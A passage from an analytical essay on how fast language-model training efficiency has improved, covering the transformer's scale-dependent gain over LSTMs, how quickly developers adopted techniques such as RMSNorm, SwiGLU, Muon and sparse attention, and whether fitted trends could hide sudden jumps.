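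Only part of the scale-dependent 88 percent of the gain arrived gradually. The transformer already gave a 77× gain at 2017 compute, when the Chinchilla correction added almost nothing. By 2023 the two together gave about 1,300×, so growing compute had multiplied the gain by 17 in six years, or about 1.6× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the original 77× accounts for a little over half of the 3,360× gain, and the later growth accounts for about a third.

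By these figures, a leading developer that went straight from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 would have seen efficiency jump by more than four years' worth of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. Scale dependence explains the steady rise that followed, but it doesn't make the initial jump more gradual.

The jump may have been much smaller in practice, because the 77× figure compares the transformer with a plain LSTM, and the best translation systems of 2017 already had attention. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate the transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, but they compare it with ensembles, which combine several separately trained models and so use several times the compute. Among single models, a translator based on convolutions used about three times the compute of the smaller transformer and scored two BLEU points lower. The gain over that system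 must therefore be more than 3×, but the comparison doesn't show how much more. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2× is also far below 77×. If the lower figures are closer to the truth, the gradual part makes up more of the transformer's total contribution.

### Fast progress or none, from the same models

Efficiency gains are measured against a reference method, and when an invention's gain depends on scale, the choice of reference can determine the result. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, in which training compute grows by 4.1× a year, the trend for notable models. The gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against dense transformers.

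Both measurements describe the same fall in loss. With the modern transformer's exponent of 0.093, a year's growth in compute multiplies excess loss by 4.1^(−0.093), or 0.88. Someone who uses dense transformers as the reference attributes this entirely to compute. Someone who uses LSTMs has to explain it with the LSTM's weaker exponent of 0.067, which would take about 7.1 times as much compute. Since physical compute grew by only 4.1×, the remaining factor of 1.73 counts as algorithmic progress. (The Retro transformer's exponent gives 1.59. The study's 63 percent lies between the two.)

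Effective compute has the same problem because it is also defined relative to a fixed older method. When it rises rapidly relative to LSTMs, an LSTM really would have needed that much more compute to match the newer models. But the rise doesn't show that researchers are still finding better methods, or that new models will improve on the ones developers use today.

The figure of zero assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2× gain, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense models grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at only 10²⁰, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. In the LessWrong discussion *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a commenter reads another study as showing a gain of 3× when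 an eighth of the model is active and 6× when a thirty-second is. If the gain grows with compute, there was some progress relative to dense transformers, and the scale-dependent share is higher than 88 percent.

### Five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments

The obvious weakness of the 3,360× figure is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by its size and training data, while the 2023 figure applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and blames the team's limited computing budget. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

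The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The published gains fit the curves only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much to match that transformer. That is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the study used. Even the 29× result may involve a little extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches the corresponding loss only at several times 10¹⁷ FLOP.

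Gundlach and colleagues tested making the difference between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, and the scale-dependent inventions still accounted for most of it in every case. The claim that a few scale-dependent inventions dominated is therefore much more secure than any particular total, provided the LSTM does have a lower exponent.

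That in turn depends on how well the team tuned the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. In one test, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that equals the gain from using about eight times the compute. The team left dropout off in the main runs, but other settings could matter as much. For example, each update to the LSTM took account of only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from all 128 in a passage.

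A better-tuned LSTM wouldn't necessarily have a better exponent. If tuning saved the same factor of compute at every scale, it would shrink the initial jump and leave the yearly growth unchanged. That growth would shrink only if tuning helped larger LSTMs more than smaller ones. When the team tried LSTMs with two layers instead of one, the two-layer models did worse at every size and had a lower exponent.

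Other evidence is mixed. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs kept up with transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, which could explain a lasting difference. However, studies by Joel Hestness and colleagues and by Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that the exponent changed little between designs.

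Ho also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't grow when compute doesn't, so something else must have contributed, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### An old invention still paying out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses these results to argue that much of the measured progress since 2018 wasn't new, and that the field is "milking ever more advantage from the one-time LSTM-to-Transformer switch". In his February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he imagines that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the usual method records another tenfold improvement in algorithms, or 39 percent a year.

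Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have increased efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. The estimate also excludes better data, faster code and methods for handling longer texts. It is only a rough guess, since Byrnes wrote the essay quickly and claims no expertise.

Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600×. Both are transformers, so replacing LSTMs can't explain any of the fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6×, better learning methods for 5× and faster code for 2.5×, with better data accounting for the rest. The 5× gain from learning methods works out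 to 26 percent a year over seven years. But Byrnes chose these factors to see whether the account could fit, so they are hardly independent evidence for it.

Byrnes is right that the growing advantage over LSTMs shouldn't count in measuring how quickly researchers find better methods, but it should count in explaining why the efficiency trend is smooth. A trend measured against a fixed old method includes the later gains from an old invention, and those gains are as regular as the growth in compute.

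### Why small tests hide large gains

A scale-dependent gain is smallest in the small models on which researchers usually test new ideas. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Retro transformer give roughly these gains:

| Transformer's training compute | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP | 1.4× |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.5× |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 29× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 130× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 600× |

Only the middle of the table is close to the compute used in the experiments. Still, a researcher who tested the transformer at 10¹³ FLOP could easily have concluded that it was a minor improvement. Some methods even look harmful at small scale. When Sanderson and colleagues tested several changes in small language models of two sizes, the changes they had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse, while the larger model performed about as well with them as the baseline.

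A new method also competes with an old one that people have spent years tuning. Suppose its true gain is 1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute, but the first version is so poorly tuned that it wastes half its compute. It looks worse than the old method until the true gain reaches 2, at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest affordable test grows by 5× a year, reaching that point takes nearly two and a half years. Conversely, Forethought argues that with today's compute, even a very bad transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

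The Chinchilla correction was hard to notice for similar reasons. Byrnes points out that it made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding the error required training many expensive models. On this view, DeepMind found the error fairly soon after it started to matter.

How quickly developers recognize a better method also affects how smoothly the gain arrives. If they adopt the method as soon as it overtakes the old one, the gain starts near zero and grows with compute. If they adopt it later, they get all the gain accumulated by then at once. In the example above, waiting another five years would raise the gain at adoption from 2× to about 8×.

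The transformer seems to have been invented well after there was enough compute for it to outperform the LSTM. Taken literally, the fitted curves for the LSTM and the Retro transformer cross somewhere below 10¹³ FLOP, which the GPU used for the 2014 attention experiments could perform in a few seconds. If someone had invented the transformer when training runs were that small, its advantage could have grown from nothing as compute increased. By 2017, the available compute was far past the crossing point, so much of the gain was available as soon as the method existed.

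## How fast developers adopt published techniques

The transformer gives an unusually large gain. Most other techniques in a modern language model give small gains, and developers often ignored them for years after publication. Whether those delays smoothed the efficiency trend depends on whether developers then adopted the techniques one at a time or all at once.

### How old the techniques in two models were

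Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in unusual detail. Barnett chose techniques based on whether the developers had used them, not on how often other researchers cited them. The list also includes techniques from the earlier models that these two built on, and work that the developers cited as inspiration for their own techniques.

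For each of the 36 techniques, Barnett added up the compute for all the training runs in the original paper. Nine needed almost none, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently, which researchers can check without training a whole model. For the rest, compute grew by 2.53× a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86× to 3.38×. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. DeepSeek's 2024 work on a new form of attention took 1.6 × 10²³, nearly 4,000 times as much. Even so, researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

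Barnett also dates each technique, so we can work out how old it was when the model came out. The median age is 3.4 years for the 24 techniques in Llama 3 and 2.4 years for the 17 in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed five of those 17 itself, all in 2024, and without them its median would be 3.2 years. (Barnett lists two techniques, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, only under Llama 3, although DeepSeek-V3 uses both. Adding them leaves DeepSeek-V3's median at 2.4 years.)

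These ages are only upper limits on how long developers took to adopt the techniques, because they include any time the techniques had already been in use. The transformer was 7.1 years old when Llama 3 came out, but OpenAI had been training language models with it since 2018. Suppose a developer adopts one new technique every year, on the day of publication, and never drops any. After ten years, the median technique in its models is five years old, although the adoption lag is zero.

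### Four techniques from publication to standard use

Four small changes to the transformer have a good enough record to measure the lags to first use and to standard use:

- RMSNorm stabilises the numbers inside the network by dividing them by their typical size. It skips a step of the older method, which also subtracts their average.
- SwiGLU changes the feed-forward network so that one set of numbers controls how much of another set gets through.
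- Rotary position embedding rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares, by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the result reflects how far apart two tokens are.
- Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several parts of the attention calculation share the same stored data.

The table gives the share of new models that used each one, among 53 well-known language models released between June 2017 and December 2025.

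| Year | New models | RMSNorm | SwiGLU | Rotary embedding | Grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2021 | 3 | 33% | 0% | 33% | – |
| 2022 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 40% | – |
| 2023 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 2024 | 18 | 83% | 72% | 100% | 61% |
| 2025 | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% | 60% |

The early rows contain very few models, and some classifications are doubtful, particularly for grouped-query attention. Some model families also include models both with and without a technique. For example, the first OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, used ordinary attention, but a larger one released three months later used grouped-query attention. Differences of two or three models therefore mean little.

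The change in 2023 is much too big to be this kind of error. It began in February, when Meta released the first LLaMA. No earlier model on the list combined RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary embedding, but 29 of the 38 models from LLaMA onwards did. Most of the exceptions in 2024 used GeGLU, which is similar to SwiGLU and comes from the same paper.

| Technique | Published | First use | Lag to first use | Lag to standard use |
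|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 months | 40 months |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 months | 36 months |
| Rotary embedding | February 2021 | GPT-J, May 2021 | 3 months | 24 months |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months | 6 months |

The lag between publication and first use depends on what counts as first use. GPT-J used rotary embedding but had only 6 billion parameters. The first very large model to use it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, 14 months after publication. Google's T5 model of October 2019 already used a simplified normalisation almost identical to RMSNorm, so one could argue that RMSNorm's lag was zero. GeGLU appeared in a new version of T5 within eight months of publication.

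The estimates of how long techniques took to become standard are more certain for the first three, because the change was abrupt. For grouped-query attention, six months is the time from the paper's release until three of the four models released since then had used it. Lamb, whose rule of thumb was based partly on this case, counted 11 months.

### Failed ideas and closed models

All of these lags come from techniques that succeeded. Researchers have published many other changes to the transformer that no large model ever used, and nobody knows how long developers spent testing them. Barnett points out that the compute figures also leave out failed experiments, so they understate how much compute the research used. A technique published in 2024 that becomes standard in 2029 isn't in the record yet either, so recent lags look shorter than they are.

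The starting dates can be uncertain too. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) counted how often the ten largest documented language models used 26 techniques from industry. They left out weight decay, a common way to keep parameters small, because it could date back as far as 1943. For pre-normalisation, which puts the normalisation step before each layer, they found several possible origins, including a 2016 computer vision paper.

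The 22 techniques credited to Google, OpenAI and Meta each appeared in about four of the ten models on average, for a total of 87 appearances. Some of them exclude each other, which helps explain why techniques that had already succeeded somewhere were not used in more of the models. A model needs only one way to represent the order of tokens, for instance, and the list has four.

Cottier and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because their developers had published too little about them. This leaves a serious gap at the frontier, since the adoption record mostly describes open models, which usually trail the frontier by some months. A closed laboratory may have used a technique long before the first open model did, or even before anyone published it, so the true lag to first use could be shorter than the recorded one. Developers of closed models may also have skipped techniques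 that are standard in open ones.

### Why good techniques wait

RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary embedding were published over a period of 18 months but became standard at the same time, probably because developers copied all three from LLaMA instead of judging each one separately. Meta had shown that the combination worked in a model with 65 billion parameters, and researchers could obtain the model. Other developers then wrote fast code for the same parts, which made it harder to choose different ones.

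Other developers also reused the design of DeepSeek-V3. According to Raschka (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI used essentially the same design for Kimi K2 seven months after DeepSeek-V3 came out, with more experts and fewer attention heads. Five months later, the French company Mistral used it for Mistral Large 3, changing little except the number and size of the experts.

Developers who copy a whole design also avoid the compute needed to test its parts at scale. The compute used in experiments introducing new techniques has grown by about 2.5× a year in Barnett's data, compared with 5× a year for frontier training runs. If both rates hold, the compute used in a typical paper's experiments halves every year relative to the training run where a developer would have to risk the technique. However, Barnett counts only the first paper on each technique, and later tests at larger scale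 often take much more compute.

Grouped-query attention had several advantages that RMSNorm and SwiGLU lacked. The memory it saves is easy to calculate in advance, and saving memory makes a model cheaper to run for every user. The paper also showed how to convert an existing model to use the method, so developers could try it without training a new model from scratch. The method is a milder form of multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer had published in 2019. Counting from that publication, the idea took more than three and a half years to reach Llama 2.

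Even two months is a surprisingly short lag, because training a large model can take that long by itself. Meta may well have been trying something similar before the paper appeared.

By contrast, developers who ignored RMSNorm and SwiGLU lost little efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues' Retro transformer, which undid four such improvements, needed only 1.33× as much compute as the modern one. At Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, a gain of that size takes about three and a half months. So if LLaMA had made every developer switch on the same day, the efficiency trend would hardly have changed. Developers took a long time to adopt these parts, but the gains were too small for the delays to explain much of the trend's smoothness.

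### Muon

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, which dates from 2017. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the adjustment for each grid of parameters as a whole and evens it out so that a few directions don't dominate.

The Muon optimizer was first used in a very large model in July 2025, when Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Raschka notes that nobody had previously shown that Muon worked in models above 16 billion parameters. Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, used Muon for GLM-4.5 in the same month. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that both companies kept it for later models.

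Smaller teams followed, with some caution. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a team building open models for Portuguese compared AdamW alone with a mixture of AdamW and Muon, on about 25 billion tokens each. With Muon, the size of the adjustments varied much less from step to step (0.077 against 0.191 on the team's measure). The team then used Muon for the attention and feed-forward parameters and kept AdamW for the rest. The pilot gave evidence that training would be stable, but it didn't establish a compute saving.

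Existing models are partly tied to the optimizer that trained them. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* confirms that if a model was pre-trained with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, further training works worse with Muon than with Adam. Adam is likewise the worse choice for models pre-trained with Muon. Restricting how much the further training can change the model largely fixes the problem, but a developer who wants Muon's full benefit still has a reason to wait until its next model to adopt it.

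### DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention

While a model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses this data into fewer numbers. The company published the method in May 2024 together with DeepSeek-V2, which already used it. Other developers took 14 months (Kimi K2), 19 months (Mistral Large 3) and 21 months (Zhipu AI's GLM-5) to release models with latent attention. In Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3, it came as part of a proven design copied from DeepSeek-V3.

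Sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, uses a quick scoring step to pick out a limited number of earlier tokens, such as 2,048 out of 128,000, and runs the full attention calculation only on those. It reportedly cut the cost of training and running models on long texts by more than half. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists the main open developers that adopted it or a variant of it. The date for MiniMax comes from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

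| Developer | First model with sparse attention | Date | Months after DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 5 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 11 |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | August 2026 | 11 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 13 |

Tan and colleagues also describe eleven of the best open models as of 22 September 2026, six of which select tokens or blocks in this way. By that count, sparse attention had just become standard among leading open models, a year after its first use. But MiniMax and Alibaba designed their own versions, so part of what spread was the general idea.

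A widely adopted technique can still be worse in some respects. Ding proves that, under certain limits on depth and memory, models with sparse attention do little better than guessing on a task that a two-layer model with full attention solves perfectly. The task requires combining information from the whole text to work out which item to look up. Ding suspects that this weakness helps explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones since mid-2026. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence because open and closed developers also differ in computing budgets and training data.

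Some techniques don't spread through the whole market, contrary to the assumption behind the logistic curve. MiniMax used a form of linear attention in its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2. Raschka reports that the company had found linear attention worked well on ordinary prompts but poorly on reasoning and long conversations. For M3, MiniMax switched to sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers.

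Across 58 model releases, Tan and colleagues find that developers are using a wider variety of designs. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026. For attention, at least, developers now use several competing methods, so when some of them switch from one to another, the average model changes less than it would if everyone switched.

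### Training runs that bundle many changes

Developers can't add most of these techniques to a finished model, so they wait for the next big training run. Meta released its first four generations of Llama in February 2023, July 2023, July 2024 (for the largest Llama 3) and April 2025. The gaps were 5, 12 and 9 months. A technique published at a random time in that period would have waited 4.8 months on average for the next release, even if Meta could have added it up to the day of release. Developers have to settle the design before training starts, so the actual wait is longer.

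A single model can introduce techniques that were published at different times. In February 2026, GLM-5 brought latent and sparse attention to Zhipu AI's models, although DeepSeek had published them 16 months apart. GLM-5 also had about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 combined a new optimizer with a design that was new to Moonshot AI. Anyone who compares such a model with its predecessor sees only the combined improvement and can't easily tell which change produced it.

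The ability to process images, though a capability and not a pre-training technique, spread in a similar way. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, examined records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The time from a family's first text model to its first model that handled images ranged from about 1 month for Google's Gemma to 26 months for GLM. The ability entered through a small number of new models, which many people then copied. Only 0.2 percent of fine-tunes of text models produced one that handles images, and 94.5 percent of the fine-tuned models that handled images came from a parent that already could.

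Bundling techniques into releases makes each developer's progress less steady. Suppose research improves efficiency at a steady 2.7× a year, and a developer releases a model every nine months that includes everything discovered so far. The efficiency of its latest model then stays flat between releases and jumps by 2.7^0.75, or about 2.1×, at each one. A calendar year contains one or two of these jumps, so the developer's measured growth is 2.1× in some years and 4.4× in others.

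The average over many developers can still rise smoothly if they release at different times. If ten such developers release at evenly spaced dates, a new model comes out about every 27 days and raises the average efficiency of their latest models by only 8 percent. The frontier rises in larger steps. If three equally good developers take turns releasing, it rises by 28 percent every three months. If one developer is always well ahead, it rises in that developer's full 2.1× jumps.

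So any smoothing comes from the different release dates, which are unevenly spaced. Raschka counts ten notable open models in January and February 2026 and observes that Chinese developers often release strong models around the Chinese New Year. This bunching makes even the average uneven from month to month, though it matters much less over a whole year.

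## Whether trend measurements could show a jump

Staggered release dates, slow adoption and growing compute can all turn sudden gains into a smooth trend. But the best-known trend would look smooth even without them, because the formula Ho and colleagues fitted cannot represent a jump.

### One constant rate of progress

Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law behind the Chinchilla correction, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

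L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor on loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. To allow for progress, they replace N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(q(Y − Y₀))

The fit finds the constants that best reproduce the losses of about 231 models. The values of p and q can be large or small, but each is fixed for the whole period. Effective compute is proportional to N_eff times D_eff, so for a given N and D it grows by a factor of e^(p+q) every year, which is 2.7 in the central estimate.

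Suppose all the progress between 2012 and 2023 had happened on one day in 2017. The fit would still produce a constant yearly rate, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The jump would show up only in the errors, with models from just before that day doing worse than the formula predicts and models from just after doing better.

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula. Some let the exponents change over time and predicted the data about as well as the preferred version, so the data don't establish that the rate was constant. To test for a change of pace, which is different from a jump, they also fitted separate rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The two rates differed sharply when the dividing year was 2017, but only slightly for the other years. That is suggestive, since the transformer appeared in 2017, but the data from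 before then are sparse and the researchers warn that the test has little statistical power.

A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated pace of progress in computer vision can vary about tenfold depending on the level chosen. Fitting a formula avoids that choice, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this method needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

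The simpler method at least preserves jumps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. The individual records are uneven, even though Hernandez and Brown describe the gains as surprisingly regular. Efficiency rose 4.3× with a 2014 network, didn't improve again until 2017, and then rose almost fivefold within that year. But the method misses AlexNet's own breakthrough because it starts from AlexNet's level of performance.

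### Two years of progress or four

To measure the transformer's effect separately, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss by an extra constant for transformers only. Their data covered 103 transformers and 127 other models. For the same parameters, data and date, transformers had a 4.6 percent lower loss. In the fitted formula, loss falls so slowly with compute that this small difference produces the 7.2× gain, or two years of progress. The published version raises the gain to 9.6× and shortens the halving time to 6.1 months, which makes the transformer worth about 20 months of progress.

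The test compares types of model rather than dates, so it measures the transformer's advantage but not how quickly that advantage reached the average model. In the test, all other progress still follows a constant rate. The preferred formula also gives transformers and older designs the same exponents, so the estimated gain from transformers can hardly grow with scale. It is 6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

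Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a much larger gain of 60× from the switch to transformers. At a halving time of 8.4 months, that would be more than four years of progress. The number almost certainly comes from an example that Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. The 2014 system used LSTMs without attention, so the 61× includes three years of other improvements in translation, one of which was attention.

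Hernandez and Brown also compared the transformer with GNMT, which was only a year older, and found a gain of 9×. This is a better guide to how far the trend could have jumped in 2017 than the 61×, which, like Gundlach and colleagues' 77×, is measured against a plain LSTM. Two years of progress is therefore a better estimate of the jump than four.

### Differences between developers

The formula's assumption that all developers are equally efficient at any given date would, as Whitfill points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025. Random differences between developers would only add noise. They bias the estimate if developers decide how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are:

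- If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit credits the data with gains that came from the methods. Measured progress is then too slow.
- If developers with better methods can manage with less data, the fit gives data too little credit. Measured progress is then too fast.

Whitfill thinks both are plausible but finds some evidence for the second. The data exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement in loss divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the estimate nine times too high. Correcting the whole trend by that much would reduce it from 2.7× a year to about 1.12×.

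Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the full correction is probably too large. In the experiments, the exponent is measured after subtracting the floor E. Ho and colleagues' preferred fit instead sets E to zero, which by itself makes the exponent smaller. When Ho and colleagues included a floor, their halving time barely changed.

Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The standard fit gave 16.5 percent when method quality and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

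If the exponents are the only error, correcting them would hardly change how many years of progress the transformer is worth. The fit uses the same exponents to convert the transformer's lower loss into compute, so a ninefold correction would cut its gain from 7.2× to about 1.25×, which is still two years of progress at 12 percent a year.

Differences in efficiency between models could hide a jump. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds large gaps between developers and large variation even among one developer's models. If one developer suddenly became ten times as efficient, its models could still fall within the normal range, and the gain would look like noise in a trend fitted with a single rate for all developers.

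### How a tenfold jump can disappear

Suppose researchers have data on three new models a year for eight years, 24 in all. Halfway through, a new method makes every later model ten times as efficient, on top of steady progress from other sources. The measured efficiency of a typical model is off by a factor of five, or 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

1. The tenfold gain is a step of 1 on that scale.
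2. An analyst who knows the date of the step, but has to estimate the underlying slope, can measure the step with a standard error of about 4s/√n. Here s is the scatter and n is the number of models. (If the analyst also knew the slope, the 4 would be a 2. The error doubles because a steeper line can imitate part of a step.)
3. The standard error is therefore 4 × 0.7/√24, or 0.57.
4. The step is 1/0.57, or 1.75, standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of about 2.

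The analyst would miss the jump more often than not. Even if the estimate were exactly tenfold, its 95 percent interval would run from 0.76× to about 130×, which includes 1×, meaning no jump. The analyst would need about 60 models to detect the jump four times out of five.

Distinguishing a jump from a gradual gain is even harder. If the tenfold gain arrived evenly over four years centred on the date of the jump, the two paths would never differ by more than a factor of 3.2. Data from the 12 models in those four years would separate the paths by at most 1.4 standard errors. With so little data, a smooth-looking trend is almost no evidence that the gain arrived slowly.

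A fivefold scatter in measured efficiency is plausible. In Ho and colleagues' fit, a 4.6 percent error in a model's loss changes its apparent efficiency by a factor of seven, and the models in their data differ in how developers prepared the text and split it into tokens. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the learning-rate schedule, without changing the networks, often raised measured efficiency by 2× to 4×. Anson Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI that trend lines fitted to a handful of models have occasionally implied absurd rates of progress, such as 30,000× a year.

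Ho and colleagues had far more than 24 models, but the top of their interval for the transformer's gain was still 14 times the bottom. Their models were tested on three different text collections, and few were from the early years.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Developers can improve their data in many small ways, such as by filtering it more strictly or adding more worked examples. If most efficiency gains came from data, the trend could be smooth without long delays between invention and use.

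The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test models on. Spending on data also supports this view, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits that his argument rests mostly on experience, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

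Patel and Han (September 2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (the model's design and training settings) and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| What they updated from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain in compute | Average gain per year |
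|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

Data clearly mattered more than the recipe in these tests. The two gains overlap heavily, though, because updating both gave 15×, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. Once the data was updated, the newer recipe added only about 25 percent.

The experiment is better evidence for the size of the data gains than for their steadiness. One of the later collections, the Pile, did much worse than the 2019 text. Patel and Han suggest that its patents, computer code and scientific papers were little help on benchmarks made up mostly of questions in ordinary English. The yearly steps also depend on which collection was chosen for each year.

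They warn that their models were tiny by current standards. Large models may benefit less from strict filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Many changes to the recipe were meant to keep large training runs stable, and these save little compute in a small model. The experiment also left out synthetic data (text written by AI models) and examples written by experts, which may account for much of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. The best new collection in that comparison reportedly gave a tenfold gain.

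A more basic problem is that benchmark scores and loss measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and old newspaper text. Training a model on mathematics problems may raise its benchmark scores a lot while barely improving its predictions of a Wikipedia article. Millidge's own example is that Llama 2 probably still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, notes in an online discussion that their study calculates gains from loss, and that they don't claim data must explain the part of the 22,000× they couldn't account for.

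Data may therefore explain much of the progress on benchmarks since 2023, but its role in the older trend is unclear. Ho and colleagues say their formula can't separate better data from better use of the same data. Anson Ho thinks data accounts for most of the recent progress, but he isn't sure the figures support this, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on another model's output still found very fast progress.

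### Capability scores that can change pace

Some measures of what models can do make no assumption about how progress depends on time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting a simple rule:

score = σ(k(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, k is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Each model has one value of C for all the benchmarks it was tested on. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if those two have no benchmark in common. The formula doesn't include the date, so C can rise steadily, jump or stall.

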